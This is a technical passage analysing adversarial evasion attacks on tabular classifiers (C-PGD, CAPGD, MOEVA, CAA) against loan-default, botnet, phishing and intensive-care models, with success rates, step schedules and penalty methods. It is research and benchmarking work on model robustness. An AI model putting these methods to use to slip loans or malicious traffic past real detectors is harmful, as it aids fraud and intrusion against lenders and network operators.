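The loan formula fails this test. At 1% a month, a loan of 10,000 costs 332.14 a month over 36 months and 222.44 over 60 months. Both rows are feasible, so the penalty is zero at each. Their midpoint has a term of 48 months and an instalment of 277.29, but the formula gives 263.34 for 48 months, so the penalty there is almost 14. The rule that the term must be 36 or 60 months fails in the same way, since its penalty is zero at both values and 12 at the midpoint. An attack that starts at 36 months and takes small steps would have to pass through these higher penalties to reach 60, so in practice the penalty keeps the term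 at 36.

Linear equations and inequalities always give convex penalties, as do any number of them joined by "and". Joining them by "or" usually makes the penalty non-convex. Convexity also depends on how a rule is written. The packet limit has a convex penalty when written as a product, but not when written as a ratio. This may explain why the 2021 paper counts 34 of the 360 botnet relations as non-linear while the 2024 paper calls all of them linear. The 34 could be one packet limit for each direction on each of 17 ports, but this is a guess.

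C-PGD passes the remaining constraints to a repair function. In the 2024 description, this function finds constraints of the form f = ψ and sets f to the value of ψ. This repairs the instalment but not violations of an if-then rule, because such a rule doesn't fix the value of any feature.

Sources differ on when C-PGD makes these repairs. The 2021 version repairs the row and then clips it to the budget, while the 2024 formula clips first and then repairs. Yet the 2024 paper presents repair at every iteration as new in its own attack, CAPGD. TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) describes the repairs as post-processing of the generated examples.

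The order of repair and scaling matters. Suppose repair produces the 60-month loan with its correct instalment of 222.44, but the budget allows only half of that change. Scaling the change down to fit the budget gives the 48-month row, which breaks both rules. Repairing last would restore the equation, but the corrected instalment could put the row outside the budget.

### The loan and botnet experiments

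The loan dataset, LCLD, comes from Lending Club's published records of accepted loans, each with 151 features. Simonetto and colleagues kept only the loans that borrowers had repaid in full or that Lending Club had "charged off", meaning it no longer expected repayment. This left about 1.22 million loans, a fifth of them charged off. The model predicts at the time of the request whether the borrower will repay the loan, so they removed every feature that the lender learns only later. They also removed features missing from more than 30% of the training rows and redundant ones such as the loan grade, which the finer sub-grade already includes.

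The network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons and was trained on 915,000 loans. A successful attack makes it predict repayment for a loan that it would otherwise flag. Every loan in the data had already passed Lending Club's screening, so the experiment doesn't cover the weaker applications that a lender rejects.

LCLD has ten relations between features, three linear and seven non-linear. One of the simpler ones is that a borrower can't have more open credit accounts than they have ever had in total. The botnet data have 360 relations. Simonetto and colleagues attacked 4,000 loan requests and 389 botnet flows.

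They compared C-PGD with plain PGD and with a two-stage method that runs PGD and then uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to make the outputs satisfy the constraints. They also ran their search attack, MOEVA, because a failed gradient attack doesn't show whether a feasible adversarial example existed.

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate rows, combines and mutates them, and selects the survivors by three objectives: a low score for the correct class, a short distance from the original row, and a low total penalty. The penalties come from the same table that C-PGD uses, but MOEVA only compares their values, so they don't have to be differentiable or convex. MOEVA also works on random forests, which C-PGD can't attack because they have no gradients.

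MOEVA's drawback is the computation it requires. In the 2024 experiments, it produced 100 new rows in each of 100 generations and took 48 to 165 seconds for each combination of dataset and network.

The feasible success rates in the 2021 experiment were:

| Attack | Loan requests | Botnet flows |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 9.85% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 97.48% | 100% |

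The solver didn't rescue a single PGD output, because it moves rows without regard for the model's prediction.

C-PGD did better on the loans. It satisfied the constraints for 61.68% of the requests, while PGD satisfied them for none, and it fooled the model almost as often, on 22.03% of requests compared with 22.20% for PGD. But C-PGD fooled the model on about 881 of the 4,000 requests and produced a feasible adversarial example for only 394. If the attack returns one row per request, 45% of the misclassified rows were feasible, compared with 62% of all rows, so the rows that fooled the model were more likely than the others to break a constraint.

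Constraints explain little of the larger shortfall. MOEVA found feasible, misclassified rows within the same budget for 97.48% of the requests. PGD could have produced any of those rows, or infeasible ones, but it fooled the model on only 22.20% of the requests. PGD therefore also failed on most of the loan requests that C-PGD missed. A better penalty could at most have made all 881 of C-PGD's misclassified rows feasible, and the attack would still have failed on more than three quarters of the requests.

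### Step sizes and the 2024 re-test

When Simonetto and colleagues returned to C-PGD in 2024, they suspected that its search procedure weakened the attack, as well as the constraints. They pointed out that C-PGD uses a fixed schedule of step sizes, doesn't react when the loss stops improving, and always starts from the original row. Any of these would weaken plain PGD too. They also suspected that C-PGD gets stuck among infeasible rows because it doesn't check the constraints between iterations.

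Their re-test used five network architectures on four datasets. Besides the loans and the botnet traffic, these were phishing addresses, with 14 relations, and records of intensive-care patients, with 30. C-PGD hardly worked anywhere:

| Dataset | Largest drop in accuracy from C-PGD, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Phishing addresses | 4.9 |
| Intensive-care patients | 3.7 |
| Loans | 0 |
| Botnet traffic | 0 |

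C-PGD produced feasible adversarial examples for 132 original rows across all 20 combinations. On the loan data, where it had reached 9.85% in 2021, it now had no effect on any of the five networks.

Much of this failure probably comes from the step schedule. The size of step k is

$$\eta^{(k)} = \varepsilon \times 10^{-(1+\lfloor k/\lfloor K/M\rfloor\rfloor)},$$

where K is the number of steps, M is 7, and the half-brackets round down. The schedule is meant to keep the step constant for about a seventh of the run before dividing it by ten. The re-test ran only ten steps, however. A seventh of ten rounds down to 1, so the step shrinks tenfold every time: 0.1ε, then 0.01ε, then 0.001ε. If the attack scales each gradient to length 1, as L2 attacks usually do, all ten steps together cover at most 0.11ε. With the budget at 0.5, the row could move by no more than 0.056. In a run of 1,000 steps,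 the first 142 would each have length 0.1ε, enough to cross the whole budget several times.

The re-test is therefore poor evidence against penalty terms themselves. It shows that C-PGD is a weak attack with these settings, and anyone who uses it as a baseline with few steps will overestimate either the model's robustness or a rival attack's strength.

### Why C-PGD fails on the botnet data

Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's 0% success rate on botnet traffic in 2021 to the number of constraints. They argue that with hundreds of penalties in the loss, the attack has to follow hundreds of gradients that may oppose one another. Short runs can't explain the result, and neither can a lack of feasible adversarial examples, because MOEVA found one for every flow.

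Such conflicts arise, for example, when an altered flow has 10 packets and 16,000 bytes in total, but its largest single connection is listed at 16,500 bytes. The rule that no connection can exceed the total pushes the total up, while the packet limit pushes it down, because 10 packets can hold only 15,000 bytes. The two gradients cancel on the total. But the rules also push the largest connection down and the number of packets up, and neither change is opposed. The flow satisfies both rules once it has 11 packets and a largest connection of 16,000 bytes.

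Linear constraints always leave such a way out. Their penalties are convex, so the sum is too. The original flow satisfies every rule, so the sum reaches zero inside the budget, and descent on a convex function can't stall above its minimum if the steps are suitably small. Opposing gradients can make the path zigzag and slow the attack down, but stopping it altogether requires some other cause, and there are several candidates.

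A linear penalty rises at a constant rate as the constraint violation grows. If the classification loss rises faster than that in the same direction, violating the constraint increases the combined loss, so the attack will keep violating it. This can happen even with a single constraint, so it doesn't require constraints to conflict.

The number of relations alone could also make feasible rows rare, even if no gradients oppose each other. If each relation held in 99% of the altered rows, independently of the others, all ten loan relations would hold in about 90% of rows, but all 360 botnet relations would hold in under 3%. These figures are only illustrative, because real constraints aren't independent. Packet and connection counts must also be whole numbers, and rounding them can break a relation that the unrounded values satisfied.

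The 2021 experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The botnet traffic has 360 relations and the loans have 10, but the two cases also differ in the number of features (756 and 47), the network and the budget. A cleaner test would be to attack the same flows with 10, then 50, then all 360 relations. Another would be to start from infeasible PGD outputs and minimize only the penalties. If the rows became feasible, opposing gradients would not be what stopped the attack.

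Maxime Cordy, one of the paper's co-authors, gave TechTalks a different reason for C-PGD's limited success. He said that many constraints in real applications are not differentiable, so a gradient attack can't include them in its loss. This explanation fits the loan data, where seven of the ten relations are non-linear, but not the botnet data, where at least 326 of the 360 relations are linear and C-PGD did worse.

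In the 2024 experiments, CAPGD left the accuracy of all five botnet networks unchanged, even though it starts with a step of 2ε instead of 0.1ε, adapts its step size and also tries a random starting point. Running it for more steps didn't help. Small steps and an unlucky starting point are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the result is equally consistent with conflicting gradients, a classification loss that outweighs the penalty, and broken whole-number rules.

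MOEVA also failed on two of the five networks, TabTransformer and STG, at the standard budget, even with ten times as many generations, so there may have been no adversarial examples for a gradient attack to find. The clearest comparison is on TabNet, where CAPGD left accuracy at 96.1%, while MOEVA reduced it to zero within the same distance and under the same 360 constraints.

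## Penalty terms combined with repair in CAPGD

Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) maximises the same penalised loss as C-PGD. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) present it as a remedy for four faults they suspected in C-PGD. CAPGD replaces the fixed step-size schedule with a step size that depends on whether the loss is rising, so the attack can react when progress stops. It starts from a random row as well as the original one, and it repairs the row at every iteration to avoid getting stuck among infeasible rows. It also adds momentum, which is standard in image attacks.

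### One iteration

Write L′ for the penalised loss, P for the projection onto the ε-ball and R for the repair. From row x^(k), CAPGD computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla L'(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = R\Big(P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)\Big)$$

The first line is an ordinary gradient step. The second moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. Steps in a constant direction keep their full length, while steps that reverse direction each time settle at 60% of it. Momentum therefore dampens the zigzags that opposing penalties can cause.

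The step size η starts at 2ε, the diameter of the ball. The 2024 formula multiplies η by the raw gradient. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, first divides the gradient by its L2 norm, so η is the length of the step.

At certain checkpoints, CAPGD halves η if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′.
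2. The attack didn't halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest L′ so far hasn't risen since then.

The 2024 paper's description of the first condition contradicts its formula. As described, the condition holds if the loss rose in at least 75% of the steps, which would shrink the step size when the attack is going well. The formula instead requires that the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps, which fits the stated aim of keeping the step size while the loss grows.

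The checkpoints fall after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations, rounded up. In a run of ten, they fall after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With intervals this short, one step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve η, because two successes out of three or one out of two is below the 75% threshold. The steps can shrink from the full width of the ball to less than a tenth of ε during the run.

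CAPGD returns the row with the highest penalised loss, whereas C-PGD returns its last row. CAPGD's rule can still discard a successful attack. Suppose one row is feasible and the model gives the correct class a probability of 40%, so the penalised loss is 0.92. Another row lowers that probability to 10% but has a penalty of 0.5, so its penalised loss is 1.80. The printed algorithm keeps the second row, which counts as a failed attack because it is infeasible.

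CAPGD has two starting points, the original row and a random point in the ball. The random start is meant to reduce the risk that the attack gets stuck from the beginning near a peak of the loss where every row is infeasible. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues found that their search attack MOEVA worked better when it started from copies of the original row than from random rows, because the original already satisfies the constraints.

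### The repair operator

The repair operator checks each constraint of the form f = ψ, where f is a single feature. If the equation doesn't hold, the operator sets f to the value of ψ. The penalty for the equation stays in the loss, but gradient steps alone rarely make the two sides exactly equal. The 2023 version also rounds whole-number features towards their original values, so that rounding can't push them past a bound.

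The operator does not repair any other relations. The 2023 paper explains that repairing them could lead to circular violations, where fixing one constraint breaks another and fixing the second breaks the first again. A preprint of the 2024 paper says the operator "projects back" each row into the valid data space, but the operator doesn't look for the nearest feasible row.

Repair also weakens the gradient because a repaired row satisfies its equations. Their penalties are then zero, and software normally treats the slope of an absolute value at zero as zero. Apart from rounding errors, the next gradient step therefore contains no information about these equations, and the attack can move in the wrong direction.

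In the loan example, the loan amount is divided by 40,000 and the instalment by 2,000. With the rate and term fixed, each scaled unit added to the loan adds 0.66 to the instalment. If the loss rises by 1 per unit of loan and falls by 4 per unit of instalment, the gradient step raises the loan and lowers the instalment. Repair then raises the instalment to match the larger loan. The loss therefore changes by 1 − 4 × 0.66 per unit of loan, a fall of about 1.6, so the attack should have lowered the loan. ConAML's treatment of dependent sensors has the same flaw. CAPGD measures the loss after the repair, so it would detect the fall and halve its step, but a shorter step in the same direction would still lower the loss.

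### The order of clipping and repair

CAPGD repairs each row after clipping it, so the repair can undo the clipping.

Suppose a step raises the loan from 10,000 to 30,000. On the same scales as before, this is a change of 0.5, which equals the budget in the 2024 experiments, so clipping does not alter it. Repair then raises the instalment from 332.14 to 996.43, a change of 0.33 in a second feature. The total L2 distance is now 0.60, which puts the row outside the ball.

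If the order were reversed, the attack would repair the row first and then shrink the whole change to length 0.5. The equation would still hold in this case, because the instalment is proportional to the loan when the rate and term are fixed. If the step had also changed the term, shrinking would break the equation, as it did for the 48-month loan in the previous section.

Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that repair can push a row over the budget and write that each iteration brings it back. In their algorithm, however, that correction is the projection at the start of the next iteration, so the row isn't projected after the last repair. Their final check counts an attack as successful only if the row is misclassified, feasible and within ε. Rows left over budget by the last repair are therefore counted as failures and don't inflate the success rate.

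The released code, part of TabularBench, has separate options for repairing at each iteration and again at the end, both on by default. It also has a "margin for epsilon" of 0.05 for CAPGD and 0.01 for the combined attack described below. Presumably the attack uses a slightly smaller ball to leave room for the repairs. A margin of 0.05 wouldn't be enough in the loan example, where a change of 0.45 in the loan grows to 0.54 after repair. The documentation doesn't specify whether the code clips or repairs first.

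CAPGD could avoid the problem as FENCE does, by halving the step until the repaired row fits the budget, though this would take some extra computation.

### Datasets and networks

The 2024 experiments use the loan data (LCLD), the botnet data (CTU-13) and two further datasets.

The URL dataset, which Abdelhakim Hannousse and Salima Yahiouche published in 2021, contains 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing. Its 63 features include the length of the address, counts of special characters and strings such as "www", and whether a brand name appears in the domain. Others, such as the site's page rank, come from outside services. Seven of the 14 relations are linear, such as the limit on the hostname's length, and the other seven are if-then rules.

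WiDS comes from a 2020 competition organised by Women in Data Science. It covers 91,713 intensive-care patients, each described by 186 features, and has 30 linear relations between features. The model predicts whether a patient will survive, and the attack tries to turn a correct prediction of death into one of survival. It's not obvious who would want to do this, so the dataset is more useful for comparing attacks than for studying a real threat.

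Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weights some inputs more heavily than others. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, which leaves few connections active. STG selects features through random gates, and VIME first learns from unlabelled rows. The researchers ran each attack for ten iterations with an L2 budget of 0.5 and averaged the results over five random seeds.

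The table shows the percentage of rows that each network classified correctly before and after CAPGD. It covers only rows from the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or loans that were never repaid.

| Network | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 10.9 | 69.5 → 27.1 | 75.5 → 48.0 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 12.6 | 68.3 → 0.2 | 77.5 → 61.8 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 56.3 | 67.0 → 2.6 | 72.3 → 51.4 |
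| STG | 93.3 → 72.6 | 66.4 → 55.5 | 77.6 → 65.1 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 19.3 | 67.4 → 6.3 | 79.7 → 10.2 |

C-PGD had left RLN's accuracy on the loans at 68.3%. Across all datasets and networks, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where C-PGD and LowProFool, a gradient attack that ignores relations between features, both failed. It also succeeded on every row where either of them did.

### A baseline that changed between versions

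The largest improvement over C-PGD is 81 points, for TabTransformer on URL. But much of that gap depends on which version of C-PGD serves as the baseline. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks with the same budget and number of iterations, and C-PGD did far better:

| Network on URL | Before attack | C-PGD, 2023 | C-PGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
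| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 21.8 | 91.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 | 21.7 | 92.8 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 54.7 | 90.7 | 58.2 | 56.3 |

The networks are almost certainly the same in both papers, because their accuracies before the attack and after MOEVA match. CAPGD's advantage on TabTransformer falls from 81 points to 11 when it is compared with the 2023 baseline.

On the loan data, C-PGD even beat CAPGD on two of the three networks in 2023. It reduced RLN's accuracy to 1.9%, compared with 26.5% for CAPGD, and VIME's to 13.7%, compared with 36.9%. A year later, C-PGD had no effect on either network, while CAPGD reduced RLN's accuracy to 0.2% and VIME's to 2.6%.

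Neither paper explains the change. The 2023 version of C-PGD repairs the row at every iteration, which could matter for the loans but not for URL, where repair makes no difference to CAPGD. Both papers give the same step schedule, which allows a total movement of 0.056 with ten iterations and scaled gradients. Even the strongest attack in the 2024 paper leaves RLN's accuracy on URL at 36.5% with a budget of 0.25, so C-PGD must have moved many rows by more than 0.25 to reach 21.7% in the 2023 results. The 2023 code probably used longer steps than the formula implies.

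### The ablation

Removing one part of CAPGD and leaving everything else the same is a more reliable way to see what that part contributes. Simonetto and colleagues did this for the repair at each iteration, the adaptive step size and each of the two starting points. The table shows how many percentage points robust accuracy rises when each part is removed, averaged over the five networks. A larger rise means the part matters more.

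| Part removed | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repair at each iteration | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive step size | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.0 |
| Start from the original row | 2.8 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Start from a random row | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

Repair matters only on the loan data, where it contributes more than any other part of CAPGD. On URL and WiDS, removing it changes each network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

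This is because the operator can act only on equations with a single feature on one side. LCLD has several such equations, including the instalment formula and one that sets a feature equal to a number of records divided by a number of months. URL's published examples are an inequality and an if-then rule, and the operator skips both. Simonetto and colleagues don't list the relations in WiDS, but the result suggests that they are inequalities too.

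Whether repair helps therefore depends on whether a constraint is an equation, not on whether it is linear. A penalty can push a row into the region that satisfies an inequality, where small errors do no harm, but an equation leaves no room for such errors. The if-then rules in URL are non-linear, and penalties handled them well enough for CAPGD to fool TabTransformer and RLN on most addresses. However, LCLD is the only one of the three datasets known to contain equations, so other differences between the datasets could contribute.

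The individual results for the loans vary considerably:

| Network on LCLD | Full CAPGD | Without repair at each iteration | Without adaptive steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 44.4 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| STG | 55.5 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 |

For TabNet, VIME and RLN, repair is much more important than adaptive steps. For TabTransformer, adaptive steps matter more, and for STG the two are about equal.

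Even without repair at each iteration, the attack reduced RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 5.3%. This variant probably still repairs each row once at the end, since otherwise its rows would satisfy the instalment formula only by chance. The separate options in TabularBench allow this. If so, the ablation compares repair throughout the attack with a single repair afterwards.

A single repair at the end works much better here than it did for earlier attacks. When Chernikova and Oprea repaired the finished outputs of an image attack, only 2 of 412 still fooled the model. The penalty probably explains the difference, because it keeps the row close to satisfying the equation, so the final repair changes less. Repairing throughout the attack still has an advantage, because each gradient is computed at a row whose instalment is already correct. The attack can then adjust if the recomputed instalment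 pushes the prediction back towards the correct class.

Adaptive steps have the opposite pattern and matter most on URL and WiDS. Removing them raises TabNet's accuracy on WiDS from 10.2% to 42.3%. The paper doesn't state what step size the variant without them uses. If it stays at 2ε, every step is as long as the ε-ball's diameter, and a well-chosen fixed step might make up part of the difference.

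### Why CAPGD fails on the botnet data

On CTU-13, the variants in the ablation are as ineffective as CAPGD itself. The previous section did not determine whether the number of constraints, conflicts between them or something else caused this. An appendix to the 2024 paper nearly answers this question by repeating the attack with only some of the constraints.

The 360 relations fall into three kinds. Two are equations, one for packets sent and one for packets received. Each involves 90 features and requires two sums to be equal. Another 34 are the packet limits, written as bytes / packets ≤ 1,500, which matches the 34 non-linear relations counted in 2021. The remaining 324 are inequalities between minimums, maximums or totals for a particular port and direction.

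The table shows robust accuracy after CAPGD on the three networks where the choice of constraints made a clear difference.

| Constraints in force | RLN | VIME | TabNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Only the equation for packets sent | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Only the 34 packet limits | 75.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| All 324 inequalities | 97.2 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| Half of the inequalities | 94.9 | 93.2 | 84.5 |
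| A quarter of them | 93.4 | 37.8 | 59.9 |
| A tenth of them | 85.2 | 11.3 | 43.0 |

CAPGD gets steadily weaker as more inequalities apply, but even a single equation stops it completely. Conflicts between constraints can't explain that failure, because there is only one constraint.

The repair operator doesn't help with this equation because it needs a single feature on the left, and both sides are sums. Only the penalty is left to enforce the equation, and it rarely achieves exact equality. Packet counts must also be whole numbers. If one count on the left rises by 3.2 and two counts on the right rise by 1.6 each, the sums agree, but rounding each count back towards its original value leaves a total increase of 3 on the left and 2 on the right.

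A user could rewrite the equation with one mutable feature alone on the left, and the operator could then repair it. The paper doesn't test this change, which wouldn't be enough by itself because the 324 inequalities also stop the attack almost completely.

The packet limits are the only non-linear constraints here, and they are among the easiest for CAPGD to handle. CAPGD does somewhat worse against a tenth of the linear inequalities, which is about the same number of constraints. The appendix also shows why removing one group of constraints at a time reveals little. When the equation for packets sent is removed, the one for packets received is still enough to stop the attack.

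### What a failed attack shows about robustness

On CTU-13, CAPGD alone misses the adversarial examples against TabNet that MOEVA finds for every row. BF*, an older search attack that divides numerical features into bins, also finds adversarial examples for most rows and reduces accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%.

Robust accuracy after an attack is an upper bound on the model's real robustness, because a failed attack may have followed a gradient that didn't lead it to an existing adversarial example. Constraints make such failures more likely, since a single equation that the attack never satisfies makes every attempt fail.

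Search attacks have the same limitation. RLN's accuracy on the botnet data was still 94.0% after 100 generations of MOEVA, but it fell to 24.1% after 200 and 0.0% after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search and may be robust within that budget, but the experiments don't prove it.

### CAA: gradient first, search second

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines CAPGD with MOEVA. It sets aside the rows that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD on the others. It then checks whether each output is misclassified, feasible and within the distance limit, and runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. The 2023 version ran C-PGD before both, but Simonetto and colleagues dropped it once CAPGD succeeded on every row where C-PGD did.

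Combining CAPGD with MOEVA is useful because each attack finds examples that the other misses. In a comparison that also included BF*, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 rows, MOEVA alone on 953, and BF* alone on five. CAPGD can also outperform search. On WiDS, it beat MOEVA on all five networks and took 2 to 5 seconds, compared with 48 to 77 for MOEVA.

The table gives robust accuracy and run time for some of the 20 combinations.

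| Dataset and network | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA, seconds | CAA, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| URL, STG | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 90 | 73 |
| LCLD, VIME | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |

CAA was the strongest attack, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was STG on the loans, where BF* reached 53.0% and CAA 53.6%. CAA saves the most time when CAPGD succeeds on most of the rows. On the botnet data, CAPGD succeeds on none, and CAA takes 8 to 16% longer than MOEVA alone.

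More computation doesn't always make CAA stronger. Raising MOEVA's generations from 100 to 1,000 increased TabTransformer's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 7.9% to 10.5%. MOEVA discards candidates in every generation, and when none is better than the others on all three objectives, it may discard one that already succeeds. With a population ten times as large, MOEVA's success rate no longer fell as the generations increased, but the search took 3.4 times as long.

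A larger budget can also make the attack less effective. On the same network, CAA reduced accuracy to 2.2% with an ε of 1 but only to 7.1% with an ε of 5, although the larger budget allows every row that the smaller one does. Simonetto and colleagues attribute such results to conflicts between bounds and relations. The bounds on the loan data come from the extremes in the training rows, so a large loan at a high rate can require an instalment above the highest one allowed. A repair can then satisfy both the instalment formula and the bound only if it also changes the loan, the rate or the term.

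## Penalty weights that adapt during the attack

C-PGD and CAPGD give every penalty the same fixed weight. An attack can instead adjust the weights as it runs, raising a constraint's weight while the row violates it and lowering the weight once the row satisfies it by a margin.

### Linear and quadratic penalties

Suppose an attack maximises 3x for a single feature x, and the budget allows x to rise to 5 but the constraint is x ≤ 1. The constrained solution is then x = 1. A linear penalty subtracts w × max(0, x − 1) from the objective. With w = 1, the penalised objective still rises by 2 for every unit beyond 1, so the attack raises x to 5. With any w above 3, the penalised objective falls beyond 1, so its maximum is at x = 1. The linear penalty is therefore exact, meaning that a large enough finite weight puts the maximum at the constrained solution.

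The threshold of 3 is the slope of the objective. A neural network's slope differs from row to row and changes during the attack, so nobody knows the threshold in advance. A very large weight would exceed it almost everywhere but make the search erratic. With w = 100 and a step size of 0.01, x rises by 0.03 per step until it crosses 1, and the next step lowers it by 0.97.

A quadratic penalty subtracts (ρ/2)(x − 1)² when x exceeds 1. This removes the sudden change of slope but makes the penalty too weak near the boundary. The slope beyond 1 is 3 − ρ(x − 1), which reaches zero at x = 1 + 3/ρ. The attack settles at 2 with ρ = 3 and at 1.01 with ρ = 300, and no finite ρ makes the result feasible. Raising ρ also requires smaller steps, because gradient ascent on this function diverges if the step size exceeds 2/ρ, or about 0.007 for ρ = 300. The smaller step size also slows features that the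 constraint doesn't involve.

Adding a multiplier λ solves this problem. The attack now subtracts λ(x − 1) + (ρ/2)(x − 1)² from the objective, which puts the maximum at x = 1 + (3 − λ)/ρ. With λ = 0 and ρ = 3, the attack settles at 2, as before. It then adds ρ times the violation to the multiplier, which becomes 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. This moves the maximum to exactly 1 without increasing ρ.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for this approach when training networks that must meet strict requirements. They give a non-convex problem that no fixed weight solves: minimise cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to an upper limit on sin x. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x ≈ 0.52. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the limit. For every c above 1 it gives x = 0, where sin x is further below the limit than it needs to be.

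However, this example is not evidence against C-PGD, because the term c sin x penalises x even when the constraint holds, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations. If the penalty is instead c × max(0, sin x − 0.5), any weight c above 1.73 puts the minimum at x = 0.52.

In one test by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When a multiplier replaced the fixed weight, 15 of the same 20 values worked as its step size. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. But an attack would have to repeat that search for each row, because the right weight varies by row.

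### The augmented Lagrangian

Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed combining multipliers with quadratic penalties in 1969. The combination is usually called the augmented Lagrangian because it adds quadratic terms to the Lagrangian, an older function that uses only multipliers.

The method is simplest for equations, so an inequality g(x) ≤ b first becomes g(x) + φ = b, where the slack variable φ ≥ 0 takes up the unused room. For an attack that minimises some objective F, the function is

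$$F + \lambda\,(g+\phi-b) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(g+\phi-b)^2 .$$

The attack doesn't have to search for φ. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero, and replacing a negative answer with zero, gives φ = max(0, b − g − λ/ρ). With that value inserted, the gradient of the two added terms with respect to the features is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(g-b)\big)\,\nabla g .$$

The factor in front of ∇g is the constraint's current weight. Evaluating the same expression after the step gives the next multiplier. If λ and ρ are both 3 and the constraint is x ≤ 1, the weight is 6 at x = 2 and 3 at x = 1. It is still 1.5 at x = 0.5, where the constraint holds, and reaches zero at x = 0.

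The textbook method optimises the features with the multipliers fixed, then updates the multipliers and repeats. A few hundred steps are too few for a full optimisation before every update, so an attack of that length may take only one gradient step between updates. In the example with 3x, suppose the step size is 0.1, ρ is 3, and x and λ both start at 0. Then x climbs to 1.39 while the multiplier is still too small, falls to 0.85, rises to 1.06, and gradually settles at 1. Some of the intermediate values are infeasible, so it matters which one the attack returns.

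### Adaptive weights in image attacks

Carlini and Wagner faced a similar weighting problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a term that measures how far the model is from predicting the target class. The formula has no domain constraints, so c only balances the size of the change against misclassification. Carlini and Wagner choose c by a modified binary search, which requires a separate optimisation for each value they try.

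Rony, Granger and colleagues replaced this search with a multiplier in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They found the textbook version too slow, so they updated the image and the multiplier together at every step. This made the multiplier spike, so they smoothed it by adding 90% of its old value to 10% of the new one. On one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the length of the final change to the image from 2.13 to 1.71. Until it finds an adversarial example, their attack also raises ρ by 20% after any ten steps in which the misclassification term has barely improved.

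On small colour photographs, a 100-step run of this attack fooled the networks every time, with a median L2 change of 0.40. The Carlini–Wagner attack matched both figures but evaluated the network almost 8,000 times per image, compared with 100 for the new attack. The multiplier enforces only misclassification. The only constraint on the image itself is the range of pixel values, which the attack enforces by clipping.

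### Constrained Adversarial Perturbation

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues give each domain constraint its own multiplier. They look for the smallest change δ that meets two conditions:

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(x+\delta)\le b_j \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad y\,f(x+\delta)\le c .$$

Here f is the network's score, whose sign determines the predicted class, and y is the correct class, coded as +1 or −1. The constant c is slightly below zero, for example −0.0001, so the second condition requires misclassification by a tiny margin.

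In C-PGD, greater confidence in the wrong class can improve the objective by more than a constraint violation worsens it. This formulation instead treats misclassification as another constraint. Once the score is past c, more confidence in the wrong class brings no benefit, so the attack can focus on the domain constraints and the length of δ.

Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take a gradient step on δ, using the current weights.
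2. Replace each λ_j with max(0, λ_j + ρ_j(g_j − b_j)), and update the misclassification multiplier in the same way.
3. After a set number of iterations, multiply ρ_j by a factor above 1 for each constraint that the row still violates, up to a ceiling such as 10,000.

The multipliers start at random values between 0 and 0.0001, and every ρ starts at 1. A user who considers one constraint stricter than the others can give that constraint a larger ρ.

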